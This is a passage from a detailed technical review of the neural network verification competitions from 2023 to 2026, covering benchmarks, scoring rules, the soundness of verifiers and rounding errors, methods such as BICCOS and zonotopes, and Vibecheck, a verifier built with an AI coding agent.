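| $\epsilon$ in training | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Weight of certified training | 0 | 0.01 |

The team trained both networks mainly on attacks and replaced layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales each list of numbers by its own mean and spread, which depend on the input, so a verifier would have to bound another division by a variable. Batch normalisation uses fixed constants after training and is therefore linear, which makes these networks easier to verify in this respect than ordinary transformers of the same size.

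Each property requires that a CIFAR-10 image keep its class when every input value changes by at most 1/255. The team first dropped every test image that a CROWN-like method could easily prove robust, then every image for which a thorough attack, with 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts, found a counterexample. It picked 100 of the remaining images at random for each network. With a limit of 100 seconds per instance, the 200 instances take up to about five and a half hours, just under the six that the rules allow.

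Because this filtering removes the easy and the hopeless images, a score of 50% doesn't mean that half of all images are provably robust. The filtering also leaves almost no instances where "violated" is the right answer, so a faulty verifier that always reports "holds" could get full marks. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) includes a warning from the team itself that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers.

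In 2023, Marabou reported "holds" on all 200 instances, and alpha-beta-CROWN on 79. After the competition, the alpha-beta-CROWN team discovered that Marabou's method on these networks was unsound. It had passed the problem to the commercial optimizer Gurobi, which could report that no counterexample existed when there was one.

| Year | alpha-beta-CROWN on the 200 ViT instances |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 79 settled, all "holds" |
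| 2024 | probably the best result again, judging by its total score |
| 2026 | 123 settled |

Another tool, ACT from the University of New South Wales, reported answers for all 200 instances in 2026. The next section examines those answers. After three years of work on the verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN still could not solve 77 instances, on networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters. For larger transformers, including language models, researchers have mostly had to use other kinds of guarantee or verify much weaker properties.

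### The 2023 results

Seven teams took part in 2023, four fewer than the year before. MN-BaB and VeriNet, which had come second and third in 2022, did not return. The competition had ten scored benchmarks and four unscored ones. The scoring rules were the same as in 2026, with no speed bonus and the higher penalty for wrong answers.

| Verifier | Score | "Holds" | "Violated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 930.9 | 570 | 151 |
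| Marabou | 594.1 | 466 | 128 |
| PyRAT | 585.5 | 307 | 109 |
| NeuralSAT | 547.0 | 345 | 107 |
| nnenum | 441.9 | 218 | 101 |
| NNV | 176.4 | 95 | 60 |
| FastBATLLNN | 100.0 | 15 | 17 |

PyRAT comes from CEA-List, a French research institute, and NeuralSAT from George Mason University. NeuralSAT borrows from programs that solve logic problems like 3-SAT. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the combination of splits that caused it and avoids that combination later.

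Alpha-beta-CROWN won by 336.8 points, but Marabou's unsound answers on the ViT benchmark distort the scores. Marabou received 100 points for that benchmark and alpha-beta-CROWN only 39.5, because its 79 proofs were scored relative to Marabou's 200. Without Marabou's ViT answers, alpha-beta-CROWN would have had about 991 points and Marabou about 494. Marabou would have dropped from second place to fourth, and alpha-beta-CROWN would have led the new runner-up, PyRAT, by about 406 points.

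The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, also got one of the 186 ACAS Xu instances wrong. It settled the other 185, but the mistake lowered its score for the benchmark to 91.4. Nnenum settled all 186 in time, including the property about large vertical separation that Reluplex had been unable to decide in 2017.

Another new benchmark has networks that recognise traffic signs using weights that are almost all +1 or −1, and its inputs may change by between 1 and 15 brightness steps. None of the programs proved any of its 45 instances. Alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples for 42 of them, and no other program did so for more than 19.

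### BICCOS: cuts from cases already settled

In 2022 the alpha-beta-CROWN team got its cutting planes from a mixed integer solver, which may not produce any on a large network before time runs out. For 2024 the team found a way to get them from the branch and bound search itself. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, called BICCOS.

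An example is the two-input network $f = 3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ with the property $f \ge 0.5$. The earlier search split on $x_1 + x_2$ and found that $f$ is at least 1 whenever the first ReLU is inactive. The first ReLU must therefore be active in any counterexample. The verifier can add this as the cut $s_1 = 1$, where $s_1$ is 1 if the first ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive.

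In general, suppose the verifier has settled a case in which it fixed the neurons in a set $A$ as active and those in a set $I$ as inactive. A counterexample can't have exactly this combination, so

$$\sum_{i \in A} s_i - \sum_{i \in I} s_i \le |A| - 1.$$

The left side reaches $|A|$ only if every neuron in $A$ is active and every neuron in $I$ is inactive. Unlike the cut in the previous section, which held for every input, these cuts can exclude some inputs. Many inputs make the first ReLU inactive and so violate $s_1 = 1$, but the verifier has already proved that none of them is a counterexample, so the cut removes them from the rest of the search.

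The cuts don't help if they are used naively. In the example, the first ReLU is active in the only unresolved case, so $s_1 = 1$ already holds there. BICCOS avoids this problem in two ways.

One is to search several trees, each beginning with a different split. Splitting first on $x_1 - x_2$ shows, by symmetry, that a counterexample must have $s_2 = 1$. Adding this cut to the open case in the first tree makes both ReLUs active, so $f = 3 - 2x_1$, which is at least 1, and the case closes with no further split. This saves no work overall on such a small network, but in a large one the same cut can tighten many open cases. BICCOS grows shallow trees for a short time at the start, then keeps the one it has expanded most often and discards the others, though the cuts from all of them remain valid.

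BICCOS also shortens the cuts. A case settled after ten splits rules out only one combination of states for those ten neurons, and often some of the splits weren't needed. BICCOS estimates how much each split improved the bound, drops some of the least useful ones and computes the bound again. If the new bound still settles the case, the cut gets shorter, and each split removed doubles the number of combinations it excludes. BICCOS repeats this until the bound no longer settles the case. It can also merge cuts. For example, $s_1 + s_2 \le 1$ and $s_1 - s_2 \le 0$ together mean that the first neuron can't be active. Because cases with few splits give the strongest cuts, BICCOS explores the search tree level by level instead of going deep straight away.

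Zhou and colleagues reran the older versions of the verifier on the same hardware. The table gives the number of instances verified, with an upper limit for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | beta-CROWN | Cuts from a solver | BICCOS | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVAL's small CIFAR-10 networks | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, 2022 | 70 | 69 | 72 | 95 |
| CIFAR-100, 2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
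| Tiny ImageNet, 2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

The solver's cuts helped on the small networks but not on the large ones. The new cuts from BICCOS helped a little on the large networks, settling 6 of the 49 CIFAR-100 instances that beta-CROWN had left open. They helped more on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 convolutional network, where BICCOS raised verified accuracy to 54.5%, compared with 47.5% for beta-CROWN in the same test and an upper limit of 65%.

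Reported sizes for the "large" networks differ. Zhou and colleagues give 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters for the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks. The 2024 competition report lists 2.5 to 3.8 million for its versions, including two CIFAR-100 networks from the 2022 set. Neither report explains the difference, so the larger figures are weak evidence of scale.

### Two tracks and the 2024 results

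In 2024 the organisers split the competition into a regular and an extended track, each with its own ranking. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participating teams voted for it, and the extended track if it received fewer votes but at least one. Every benchmark received at least one vote that year, so for the first time since 2020 there were no unscored benchmarks. The voting rule was still in force in 2026.

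The twelve benchmarks in the regular track included ACAS Xu, CIFAR-100 and a new one on sentence classification. The extended track included the vision transformers, VGGNet16, and the power grid and traffic sign benchmarks. Teams have little reason to vote for a benchmark that their program can't read, so the vote probably moved the more unusual and demanding networks out of the main ranking.

| Verifier | Regular track | Extended track |
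|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1200.0 | 900.0 |
| PyRAT | 1000.8 | 398.5 |
| Marabou | 751.0 | |
| nnenum | 572.5 | 72.2 |
| NNV | 530.0 | |
| NeVer2 | 262.3 | |
| CORA | 251.7 | |
| NeuralSAT | 0 | 46.4 |

Alpha-beta-CROWN was best on all twelve regular benchmarks, and its total of 900.0 suggests the same for the extended track, although the report counts only eight benchmarks there. It led by 199.2 points in the regular track and by 501.5 in the extended track, where only four programs scored. In the regular track it settled 2,285 instances, compared with 1,760 for PyRAT. These counts are much higher than in 2023, mostly because of the sentence benchmark, which has 1,080 instances with a limit of 20 seconds each. Its two networks have about 4,000 parameters, so the increase is little evidence of better scalability.

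NeuralSAT's score of zero is also misleading, because the scoring program penalised NeuralSAT and CORA for correct answers in an unexpected format. Brix and colleagues added a corrected ranking to the 2024 report.

The margins may also partly reflect the choice of benchmarks and hardware. The alpha-beta-CROWN team had proposed at least five of the twenty benchmarks, and its verifier naturally handles the kinds of network it chose. The PyRAT and Marabou teams, second and third in the regular track, chose to run their tools on a machine without a graphics card, so the scores don't separate the effect of better bounds from that of a graphics card.

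## 2021 to 2026: how far the reported answers can be trusted

The organisers do not know the right answer to most instances, so they rely on disagreements between programs to find mistakes. According to Brix and colleagues, when programs disagree, the burden of proof lies with the one that reported "violated". The organisers run the network on the input that program submitted and compare the result with the property. They ignore the output values in the program's file, because some were missing and others differed from the recomputed ones. If the violation is real, every program that reported "holds" loses 150 points. If not, the program that reported "violated" loses 150 points.

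A "holds" answer therefore stands unless some program submits a valid counterexample, and nobody checks the reasoning behind it. If $p$ is the chance that another program refutes a false "holds", that answer earns on average

$$10\,(1-p) - 150\,p$$

points, which is positive whenever $p$ is below 1/16. The penalty deters unsound answers only on instances where the other programs are good at finding counterexamples.

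SobolBox bases its "holds" answers on samples. Ladner and colleagues counted 204 of these answers that earned full points in 2026. On a benchmark of image generators, SobolBox received credit for nine, one more than alpha-beta-CROWN or any other program could prove. Most of the 204 answers are probably true, but SobolBox did not prove any of them.

### Who lost points in 2026

| Program | Penalised answers | Where |
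|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, 661 of them on sentence classification |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classification, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classification |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shift, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five programs had no penalties. The table combines false answers with missing or invalid counterexamples, so it is a weaker measure of soundness than it seems. None of Agate's counterexamples were accepted, which its developer, David Shriver, blames on a last-minute bug in the code that processed them before submission. Agate's 955 penalties are therefore little evidence of whether its proofs were right.

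### Rounding

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. A 32-bit number, the usual format on graphics cards, keeps about seven significant digits, and a 64-bit number keeps about sixteen. Every addition rounds its result, so the order of the additions matters. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if a program adds from the left, and 0.6 if it adds the last two numbers first. If a property requires this sum to be at most 0.6, the same input violates or satisfies it depending on the order. A neuron in an image classifier may add up thousands of products, and software libraries order these sums differently on different processors.

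Rounding can make a verifier's lower bound slightly too high. If the true minimum of an output is −0.00000001 and the computed bound is 0.00000001, the verifier wrongly reports that the output is always positive. Even an exact proof about the real-number function may not apply to the network in use, because that network also rounds.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard demonstrated a failure of this kind in MIPVerify, a verifier that Tjeng and colleagues had built on mixed integer programming. MIPVerify is complete, so its answers would be right in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of images until MIPVerify could only just prove the network robust around them. They then found images within the permitted distance that the network misclassified when it ran as ordinary software, although MIPVerify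 had reported that none existed.

The attack needed images chosen to leave almost no margin, so it doesn't suggest that a typical "holds" answer is false. But it shows that a proof with a margin close to zero is unreliable, and the contest's rules allow such proofs without requiring tools to report the margin.

A verifier can guard against rounding errors by rounding the lower end of every range down and the upper end up, so that the computed range always contains the true one. Few teams claim to have dealt with these errors. PyRAT's developers claim "floating-point soundness on CPU", meaning on an ordinary processor. They ran PyRAT on a machine without a graphics card in 2025 but chose one with a graphics card for 2026, so the claim may not cover all of its 2026 answers. The alpha-beta-CROWN team says its verifier can use 32-bit or 64-bit numbers and makes no claim about rounding.

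### The 2025 dispute over counterexamples

Rounding also affects the counterexamples, which are supposed to be easy to check. Wu (2025) wrote in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, a message sent to the contest's mailing list on 19 November 2025, that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the 2025 contest twice, once with no tolerance and once with a small one.

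*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives two rankings of seven programs, which differ only in fifth and sixth place. The main ranking puts NNV fifth and nnenum sixth, and the alternative reverses them. A single instance can still change a program's score considerably, because a program that reported "holds" gains 10 points if the organisers reject the counterexample and loses 150 if they accept it.

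Allowing a tolerance also causes a problem, because it changes the question. The two-input network $f = 3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ has a minimum of exactly 1 on its box, at the edge $x_1 = 1$, so the property that $f$ is at least 1 holds. If the rules let an input overshoot the box by 0.0001, a program can submit the point (1.0001, 0), where $f$ is 0.9998. One program can then prove the property while another refutes it, and the rules count both answers as correct. Ladner and colleagues give this as the reason for changing the rules again.

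### The 2026 rule

In 2026 the organisers allowed no tolerance on inputs and a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ on outputs. They recomputed every output with the same version of ONNX Runtime, a program that runs networks stored in the ONNX format.

| Submitted input | Recomputed output | Points for "violated" | Effect on programs that reported "holds" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the permitted set | any | −150 | none |
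| Inside | violates the property | 10 | −150 |
| Inside | misses a violation by at most $10^{-4}$ | 10 | none |
| Inside | misses by more | −150 | none |

The rule stops programs from earning points with inputs that the property doesn't cover, but contradictory answers can still both earn full points. For example, the property that $f$ is always above 0.99995 is true, and the input (1, 0) gives $f = 1$, which misses a violation by 0.00005. A program that submits this input as a counterexample gets 10 points because the miss is within the tolerance, and a program that proves the property also gets 10 points. The tolerance is the same for every network, whether its outputs are typically around 0.01 or around 100.

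Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference run uses rounded arithmetic, so it can misjudge an input extremely close to the boundary. They ran it on the processor of whichever machine the team had chosen, and the teams in 2026 used two types, so the difference between machines that caused the 2025 dispute partly remains. The rule also covers only "violated" answers, and the contest still has no check on whether rounding has made a proof invalid.

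### SAT ReLU: answers known in advance

Some benchmarks test soundness with problems whose answers their designers already know. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built SAT ReLU from 3-SAT, the logic problem that Katz and colleagues used in their hardness proof. He generated 50 formulas that can be satisfied and 50 that cannot, with 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable.

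Each formula becomes a ReLU network with one hidden layer and two outputs. Each input represents a variable and ranges from 0 to 1. The first output reaches 1 only if all clauses are true. The second is positive whenever some input lies strictly between 0 and 1. A set of input values is a counterexample to the property if the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0, so a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

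These problems leave no margin for rounding error. The first output is exactly 1 at a solution, so if rounding lowered its computed upper bound to 0.9999999, a verifier would report that no solution exists even when one does.

| Program | "Holds", of 50 | "Violated", of 50 | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| CORA | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 |
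| ACT | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| NNV, n2v | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| nnenum | 3 | 28 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 |
| Agate | 1 | 0 | 42 |

Four programs, including alpha-beta-CROWN, got everything right. SuperSimple received all of its penalties on this benchmark, although it uses only a standard attack and standard bounds. Rounding is one possible cause. Eight programs found all 50 counterexamples, so any false "holds" would have been noticed. The organisers did not use the known answers for scoring in 2026, but they say they will look into it. The benchmark's main limitation is its simplicity, since a network with one layer of ReLUs cannot reveal a bug in how a verifier bounds a softmax, for example.

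### SoundnessBench: hidden counterexamples

The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench to catch verifiers that wrongly report "holds" on hard instances. It builds on *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, a 2024 paper by Xingjian Zhou, Huan Zhang and others. They trained networks to fail at chosen points inside the permitted set but to resist ordinary attacks, so that the failures would be hard to find. A verifier that reports "holds" on such an instance is wrong. The paper reports that the method exposed bugs in leading verifiers.

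The 2026 version has 60 instances on two networks, one plain feedforward and one residual, with about 12,000 inputs. The property holds in some of the instances.

| Program | "Holds" | "Violated" | Penalised | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 530 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 440 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 210 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 140 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
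| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | −930 |

Alpha-beta-CROWN correctly solved 59 of the 60 instances, while Vibecheck, a newcomer from Stony Brook University, solved 53 and left seven open. Alpha-beta-CROWN lost 150 points for its one wrong answer and finished with 440 points to Vibecheck's 530, which gave them benchmark scores of 83 and 100.

The error was probably a counterexample that alpha-beta-CROWN submitted and the organisers rejected, rather than a false proof. It occurred on the one instance that has neither "holds" nor "violated" as its answer in the results table. If alpha-beta-CROWN had reported "holds", it could have been penalised only if another program had found a valid counterexample, and the instance would then be listed as "violated".

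NeuralSAT's eight penalties are harder to interpret. It correctly answered all 14 instances where the property holds and gave no answer on the unresolved one, so all eight penalties were on instances with a real counterexample. Either it reported "holds" for them, the failure SoundnessBench is meant to expose, or it submitted invalid counterexamples.

The hidden failures were hard to find without a specialised search. SuperSimple's standard attack found none. On one instance only alpha-beta-CROWN found a counterexample, and it needed 82 seconds. Without that answer, a false "holds" there would have earned 10 points. Such a benchmark is therefore most useful when the organisers keep the planted counterexamples and score against them, instead of relying on a contestant to find them.

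### ACT and the vision transformers

The most surprising result of 2026 came from ACT, a program by Guanqin Zhang and Yulei Sui of the University of New South Wales. ACT reported "holds" for all 200 instances on the two small vision transformers. Alpha-beta-CROWN came next with 123, followed by Vibecheck with 111 and PyRAT with 70.

No program submitted a valid counterexample for any of the 200, so all of ACT's answers count as correct under the rules. They may in fact be correct, because the designers' filtering could have left no image with a counterexample. For the same reason, the contest was unlikely to expose a false "holds". The 2026 report neither confirms nor refutes the answers.

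One reason for caution is that ACT was well behind on other benchmarks that require difficult proofs. It proved 35 instances on the CIFAR-100 networks and 139 on sentence classification, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 127 and 418. On the distribution shift benchmark, ACT answered all 72 instances. It was right on the 64 that hold, but of the eight with counterexamples, it found one and was penalized on the other seven. Those penalties could be for false "holds" answers or faulty counterexamples. Marabou had earlier reported "holds" for every instance of this benchmark, and Brix and colleagues disclosed in their 2024 report that Marabou's method on these networks was unsound.

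However, ACT took no penalties on most of the benchmarks it entered, and on some it came close to the leaders. It proved 120 of the 121 malware classification properties that alpha-beta-CROWN proved. ACT also has a built-in test for unsoundness, which runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the values inside the network fall within the ranges that the verifier computed. For example, if a verifier claimed that a ReLU in the two-input network never outputs more than 1.5, the input (1, 1) would expose the mistake, because it produces 2. The test covers only sample inputs, so passing it does not prove that a verifier is sound.

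A test with known answers would be better evidence, but ACT did not enter SoundnessBench, and that benchmark's 2026 networks contain no attention. The 2024 paper that introduced SoundnessBench included vision transformers, and running ACT on those would test its answers directly.

ACT's answers reduced alpha-beta-CROWN's score on this benchmark from 100 to 61.5. Leaving them out would raise the scores of the other five programs that settled any instances, but would not change the ranking of the thirteen programs in the regular track. Whether the answers are right matters more for judging scalability. If they are, every instance on these transformers is solved at this $\epsilon$; otherwise, more than a third are still open three years after the benchmark first appeared.

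### Proofs that a separate program can check

A more general solution is to make a verifier record why a property holds, in a form that a much simpler program can check. Farkas' lemma makes this possible for linear constraints. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, there are always non-negative numbers by which one can multiply the inequalities so that they add up to an obvious contradiction. The verifier can record these multipliers as its proof.

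The two-input network with the property $f \ge 0.5$ illustrates a complete proof. The verifier closed three cases in the earlier branch and bound search. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two ReLU outputs, then $f = 3 - r_1 - r_2$, so a counterexample would need $r_1 + r_2 > 2.5$.

| Case | Inequalities | Multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive | $r_2 > 2.5$, $\;r_2 \le \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) + 1$, $\;x_1 \le 1$, $\;-x_2 \le 1$ | 1, 1, ½, ½ | $2.5 < 2$ |
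| Both active | $2x_1 > 2.5$, $\;x_1 \le 1$ | 1, 2 | $2.5 < 2$ |
| First active, second inactive | $x_1 + x_2 > 2.5$, $\;x_1 \le 1$, $\;x_2 \le 1$ | 1, 1, 1 | $2.5 < 2$ |

The checker confirms that the three cases cover everything, then multiplies and adds. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers, so a bug in the search cannot make a false proof pass. The checker must also confirm the upper line in the first row, which is valid only because the ReLU's input stays between −2 and 2, so the proof has to justify the ranges as well.

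Omri Isac, Clark Barrett, Min Zhang and Guy Katz added proofs of this kind to Marabou in 2022, in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. They reported that on the ACAS Xu networks it produced proofs in almost all cases with minimal extra running time. But those networks have 300 ReLUs, and Marabou derives such multipliers anyway. The NeuralSAT team has since developed a proof format that different verifiers can share, with a separate checker, which it tested on 400 problems.

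For larger searches, the size of the proof and the time needed to check it depend mostly on the number of cases. On the smallest of the three CIFAR-10 networks in their tests, Wang and colleagues' beta-CROWN examined an average of 208,000 cases per property, about half of which would be closed cases that need their own multipliers. With 1,000 four-byte multipliers per closed case, the proof of one property would take up roughly 0.4 gigabytes. If the checker instead had to solve a new linear program for each closed case, at the 2.3 seconds that the older verifier in the same comparison needed, it would take almost three days to confirm a result that beta-CROWN produced in two minutes.

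Verifiers like alpha-beta-CROWN should be able to do better, because the slopes and multipliers they tune already determine a bound. A checker could repeat only the final backward pass for each closed case, with careful rounding, and skip the tuning. The contest does not require anything like this yet. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs for "holds" answers as a longer-term goal.

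## 2025 and 2026: nearly solved benchmarks and a rival written with an AI coding agent

Eight teams submitted programs in 2025, and one withdrew while the organisers were testing them. Kaulen and colleagues rank alpha-beta-CROWN first, its fifth win in a row, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA (from the Technical University of Munich), NNV (from Vanderbilt University), nnenum and SobolBox. The regular track had 16 benchmarks and the extended track had nine.

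### Clip-and-Verify

Alpha-beta-CROWN's new component in 2025 was Clip-and-Verify, which removes the parts of a case that an existing bound has settled. For the two-input network $f = 3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, CROWN's first bound was $f \ge 1 - x_1$, which is too weak to prove $f \ge 0.5$ on the whole box. But the bound rules out a counterexample wherever $x_1$ is at most 0.5, so the verifier can shrink the box to $0.5 \le x_1 \le 1$ and start again.

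On the smaller box, both ReLU inputs lie between −0.5 and 2, instead of −2 and 2. The upper line becomes $0.8z + 0.4$, and the backward pass gives

$$f \ge 2.2 - 1.6\,x_1,$$

which is at least 0.6. The property holds, and the verifier didn't have to split anything, whereas plain branch and bound needed three cases.

The team applies clipping both when it splits the input box and when it splits ReLUs, and reports that the method cuts problem size and running time by more than half on neural Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function decreases along every path of a controlled system, which proves that the controller brings the system to rest. The contest has a benchmark of this type, with a single network of 275 parameters and six inputs. In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 80 instances, 68 of them with proofs. No other program proved any, even though the network is so small.

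### The 2026 ranking

Eleven teams entered thirteen programs in 2026, with Stony Brook and Vanderbilt entering two each. The regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. Ladner and colleagues give these results for it:

| Program | Place in 2025 | Score in 2026 | "Holds" | "Violated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | new | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
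| PyRAT | 3 | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 5 | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | 4 | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 |
| Bright | new | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| n2v | new | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 |
| SuperSimple | new | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |
| ACT | new | 650.3 | 799 | 759 |
| nnenum | 6 | 489.3 | 683 | 695 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 450.8 | 204 | 355 |
| Agate | new | 0 | 254 | 0 |

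Alpha-beta-CROWN won by 65.4 points, or 2.7% of the possible 2,400, compared with a lead of 16.6% in the 2024 regular track. In the extended track, it settled all 245 instances across six benchmarks and scored 600 points. Vibecheck scored 574.0, PyRAT 478.0 and NNV 271.3.

Some of the "holds" answers in the table may be statistical. NNV and its Python successor, n2v, include a method based on conformal prediction, which uses sampled runs of the network to estimate bounds that hold with a stated probability. NNV's developers say this method scales better to large networks. The results don't show how many of NNV's 1,028 "holds" answers came from it. This matters most for benchmarks with larger networks, such as the CIFAR-100 image classifiers, where NNV reported 93 "holds" answers and PyRAT reported 88.

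### PyRAT: zonotopes

PyRAT encloses the possible values of a network in zonotopes. A zonotope describes each quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared noise terms, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1. In the two-input network the inputs are simply $x_1 = e_1$ and $x_2 = e_2$. An unstable ReLU gets a band with parallel sides, and a new noise term says where in the band the output lies. For inputs between −2 and 2, the two ReLU outputs are

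$$r_1 = \tfrac12(e_1 + e_2) + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 e_3, \qquad r_2 = \tfrac12(e_1 - e_2) + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 e_4.$$

Subtracting both from 3 cancels $e_2$:

$$f = 2 - e_1 - \tfrac12 e_3 - \tfrac12 e_4.$$

So $f$ lies between 0 and 4. The lower end matches CROWN's bound, and interval arithmetic gave −1. (Intervals do better at the upper end, where they give the exact maximum of 3.)

CROWN works backwards and needs a separate pass for each quantity it bounds. A zonotope goes forward through the network once and gives a range for every neuron, but it adds a new noise term for each unstable ReLU. It is also restricted to a lower line with the same slope as the upper one. On the one-input network $g$ from the section on alpha-CROWN, whose true minimum is 0.1, the zonotope gives a lower bound of −0.4, while alpha-CROWN gives −0.15 after tuning the slopes.

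PyRAT combines several kinds of zonotope with branch and bound, splitting the inputs on small problems and the ReLUs on larger networks. It settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances and 15 of the 18 VGGNet16 instances. It fell behind alpha-beta-CROWN on the residual image classifiers, settling 119 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances against 160 for alpha-beta-CROWN, and 110 of the 200 Tiny ImageNet instances against 177.

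### NeuralSAT: learning from contradictions

NeuralSAT treats each ReLU as a true-or-false variable, true if the neuron is active, and repeats four steps:

1. It guesses the state of one ReLU.
2. It applies the rules it has recorded so far, which may force the states of other ReLUs.
3. It bounds the network for the states fixed so far.
4. If the bound excludes a counterexample, it works out which of the fixed states were responsible, records a rule against that combination and goes back.

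Suppose the program has found that no counterexample has neurons 1 and 2 active and neuron 3 inactive. It then makes neuron 3 active whenever the search makes neurons 1 and 2 active, and doesn't have to compute a bound for the inactive case. Alpha-beta-CROWN's BICCOS method also learns from settled cases, but it turns them into linear inequalities that tighten the bounds of the remaining cases.

NeuralSAT's developers say it needs no tuning. It dropped from second place to fourth in 2026, although the two reports list the same version of its code. If both entries are right, stronger competitors account for part of the drop. Penalties also reduced its score to zero on SoundnessBench and on sentence classification, where it got 963 of 1,080 instances right. If it had returned "unknown" instead of each penalised answer, it would have scored about 1,866 and finished ahead of PyRAT.

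### Vibecheck

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using mostly the Opus 4.8 model. They describe it as "vibe-coded", a term for telling an AI system in plain language what a program should do and letting it write the code. Bak also wrote nnenum, so an expert was directing the agent.

Vibecheck combines most of the methods in this field, including linear bound propagation, zonotopes, tuned ReLU slopes in the style of alpha-CROWN, mixed integer programming and star sets. Star sets describe a region by linear constraints and are the basis of nnenum and NNV. A branch and bound solver, which the developers call "maybe new", does the splitting on the graphics card.

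Vibecheck tied with alpha-beta-CROWN on 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. They differed on the other eleven:

| Benchmark | Instances | Settled by alpha-beta-CROWN | Settled by Vibecheck | Vibecheck's score relative to alpha-beta-CROWN's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 45 | 36 | 22 | −38.9 |
| Certified training | 60 | 38 | 33 | −13.2 |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 18 | 16 | −11.1 |
| ViT | 200 | 123 | 111 | −6.0 |
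| NN4Sys (computer systems) | 194 | 194 | 184 | −5.2 |
| YOLO (object detection) | 72 | 66 | 64 | −3.0 |
| Power grids | 69 | 68 | 66 | −2.9 |
| Malware | 150 | 150 | 148 | −1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 160 | 158 | −1.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 177 | 178 | +0.6 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 59 | 53 | +17.0 |

Almost half of the points Vibecheck lost were on the traffic sign networks, where programs found counterexamples but no proofs. It led on SoundnessBench because alpha-beta-CROWN was penalised for one answer. Vibecheck was also ahead, by 646.1 points to 643.9, on the seven regular benchmarks that the Illinois team proposed, although these might have favoured that team's own verifier.

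Vibecheck received no penalties and had a perfect result on SAT ReLU, which is reasonable evidence that its proofs are sound, at least for ordinary ReLU networks.

Wehbe and Bak had access to a lot of public code and contest data. The alpha-beta-CROWN team publishes its main program and a separate copy of each year's contest entry, and the code of nnenum, NNV, NeuralSAT and the auto_LiRPA library is also public. The 2025 contest had already used 23 of the 24 regular benchmarks. The organisers put each edition's problems and results online, so a developer could compare a new verifier's answers with those of earlier programs on each instance. Ladner and colleagues reprint the developers' list of techniques, but the list doesn't show which existing code the agent read or reused.

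The five benchmarks that were new in 2026, one in the regular track and four in the extended track, give a rough idea of how Vibecheck does without past results to compare with. Vibecheck trailed alpha-beta-CROWN by an average of 7.8 points on them, compared with 2.1 points on the 25 older benchmarks. This is weak evidence, because a single benchmark caused most of the difference and all the new problems were public before the programs were due.

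Wehbe and Bak also entered nnenum, with Eli Pregerson. It settled 1,378 regular instances to Vibecheck's 3,108, although it ran without a graphics card and supports fewer kinds of network. Vibecheck shows that by 2026 two people with a coding agent could, in a couple of months, build a verifier close to the best one. It is much weaker evidence of how far verification can scale, because it did not prove more properties than alpha-beta-CROWN on any regular benchmark.

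### SuperSimple and the easy benchmarks

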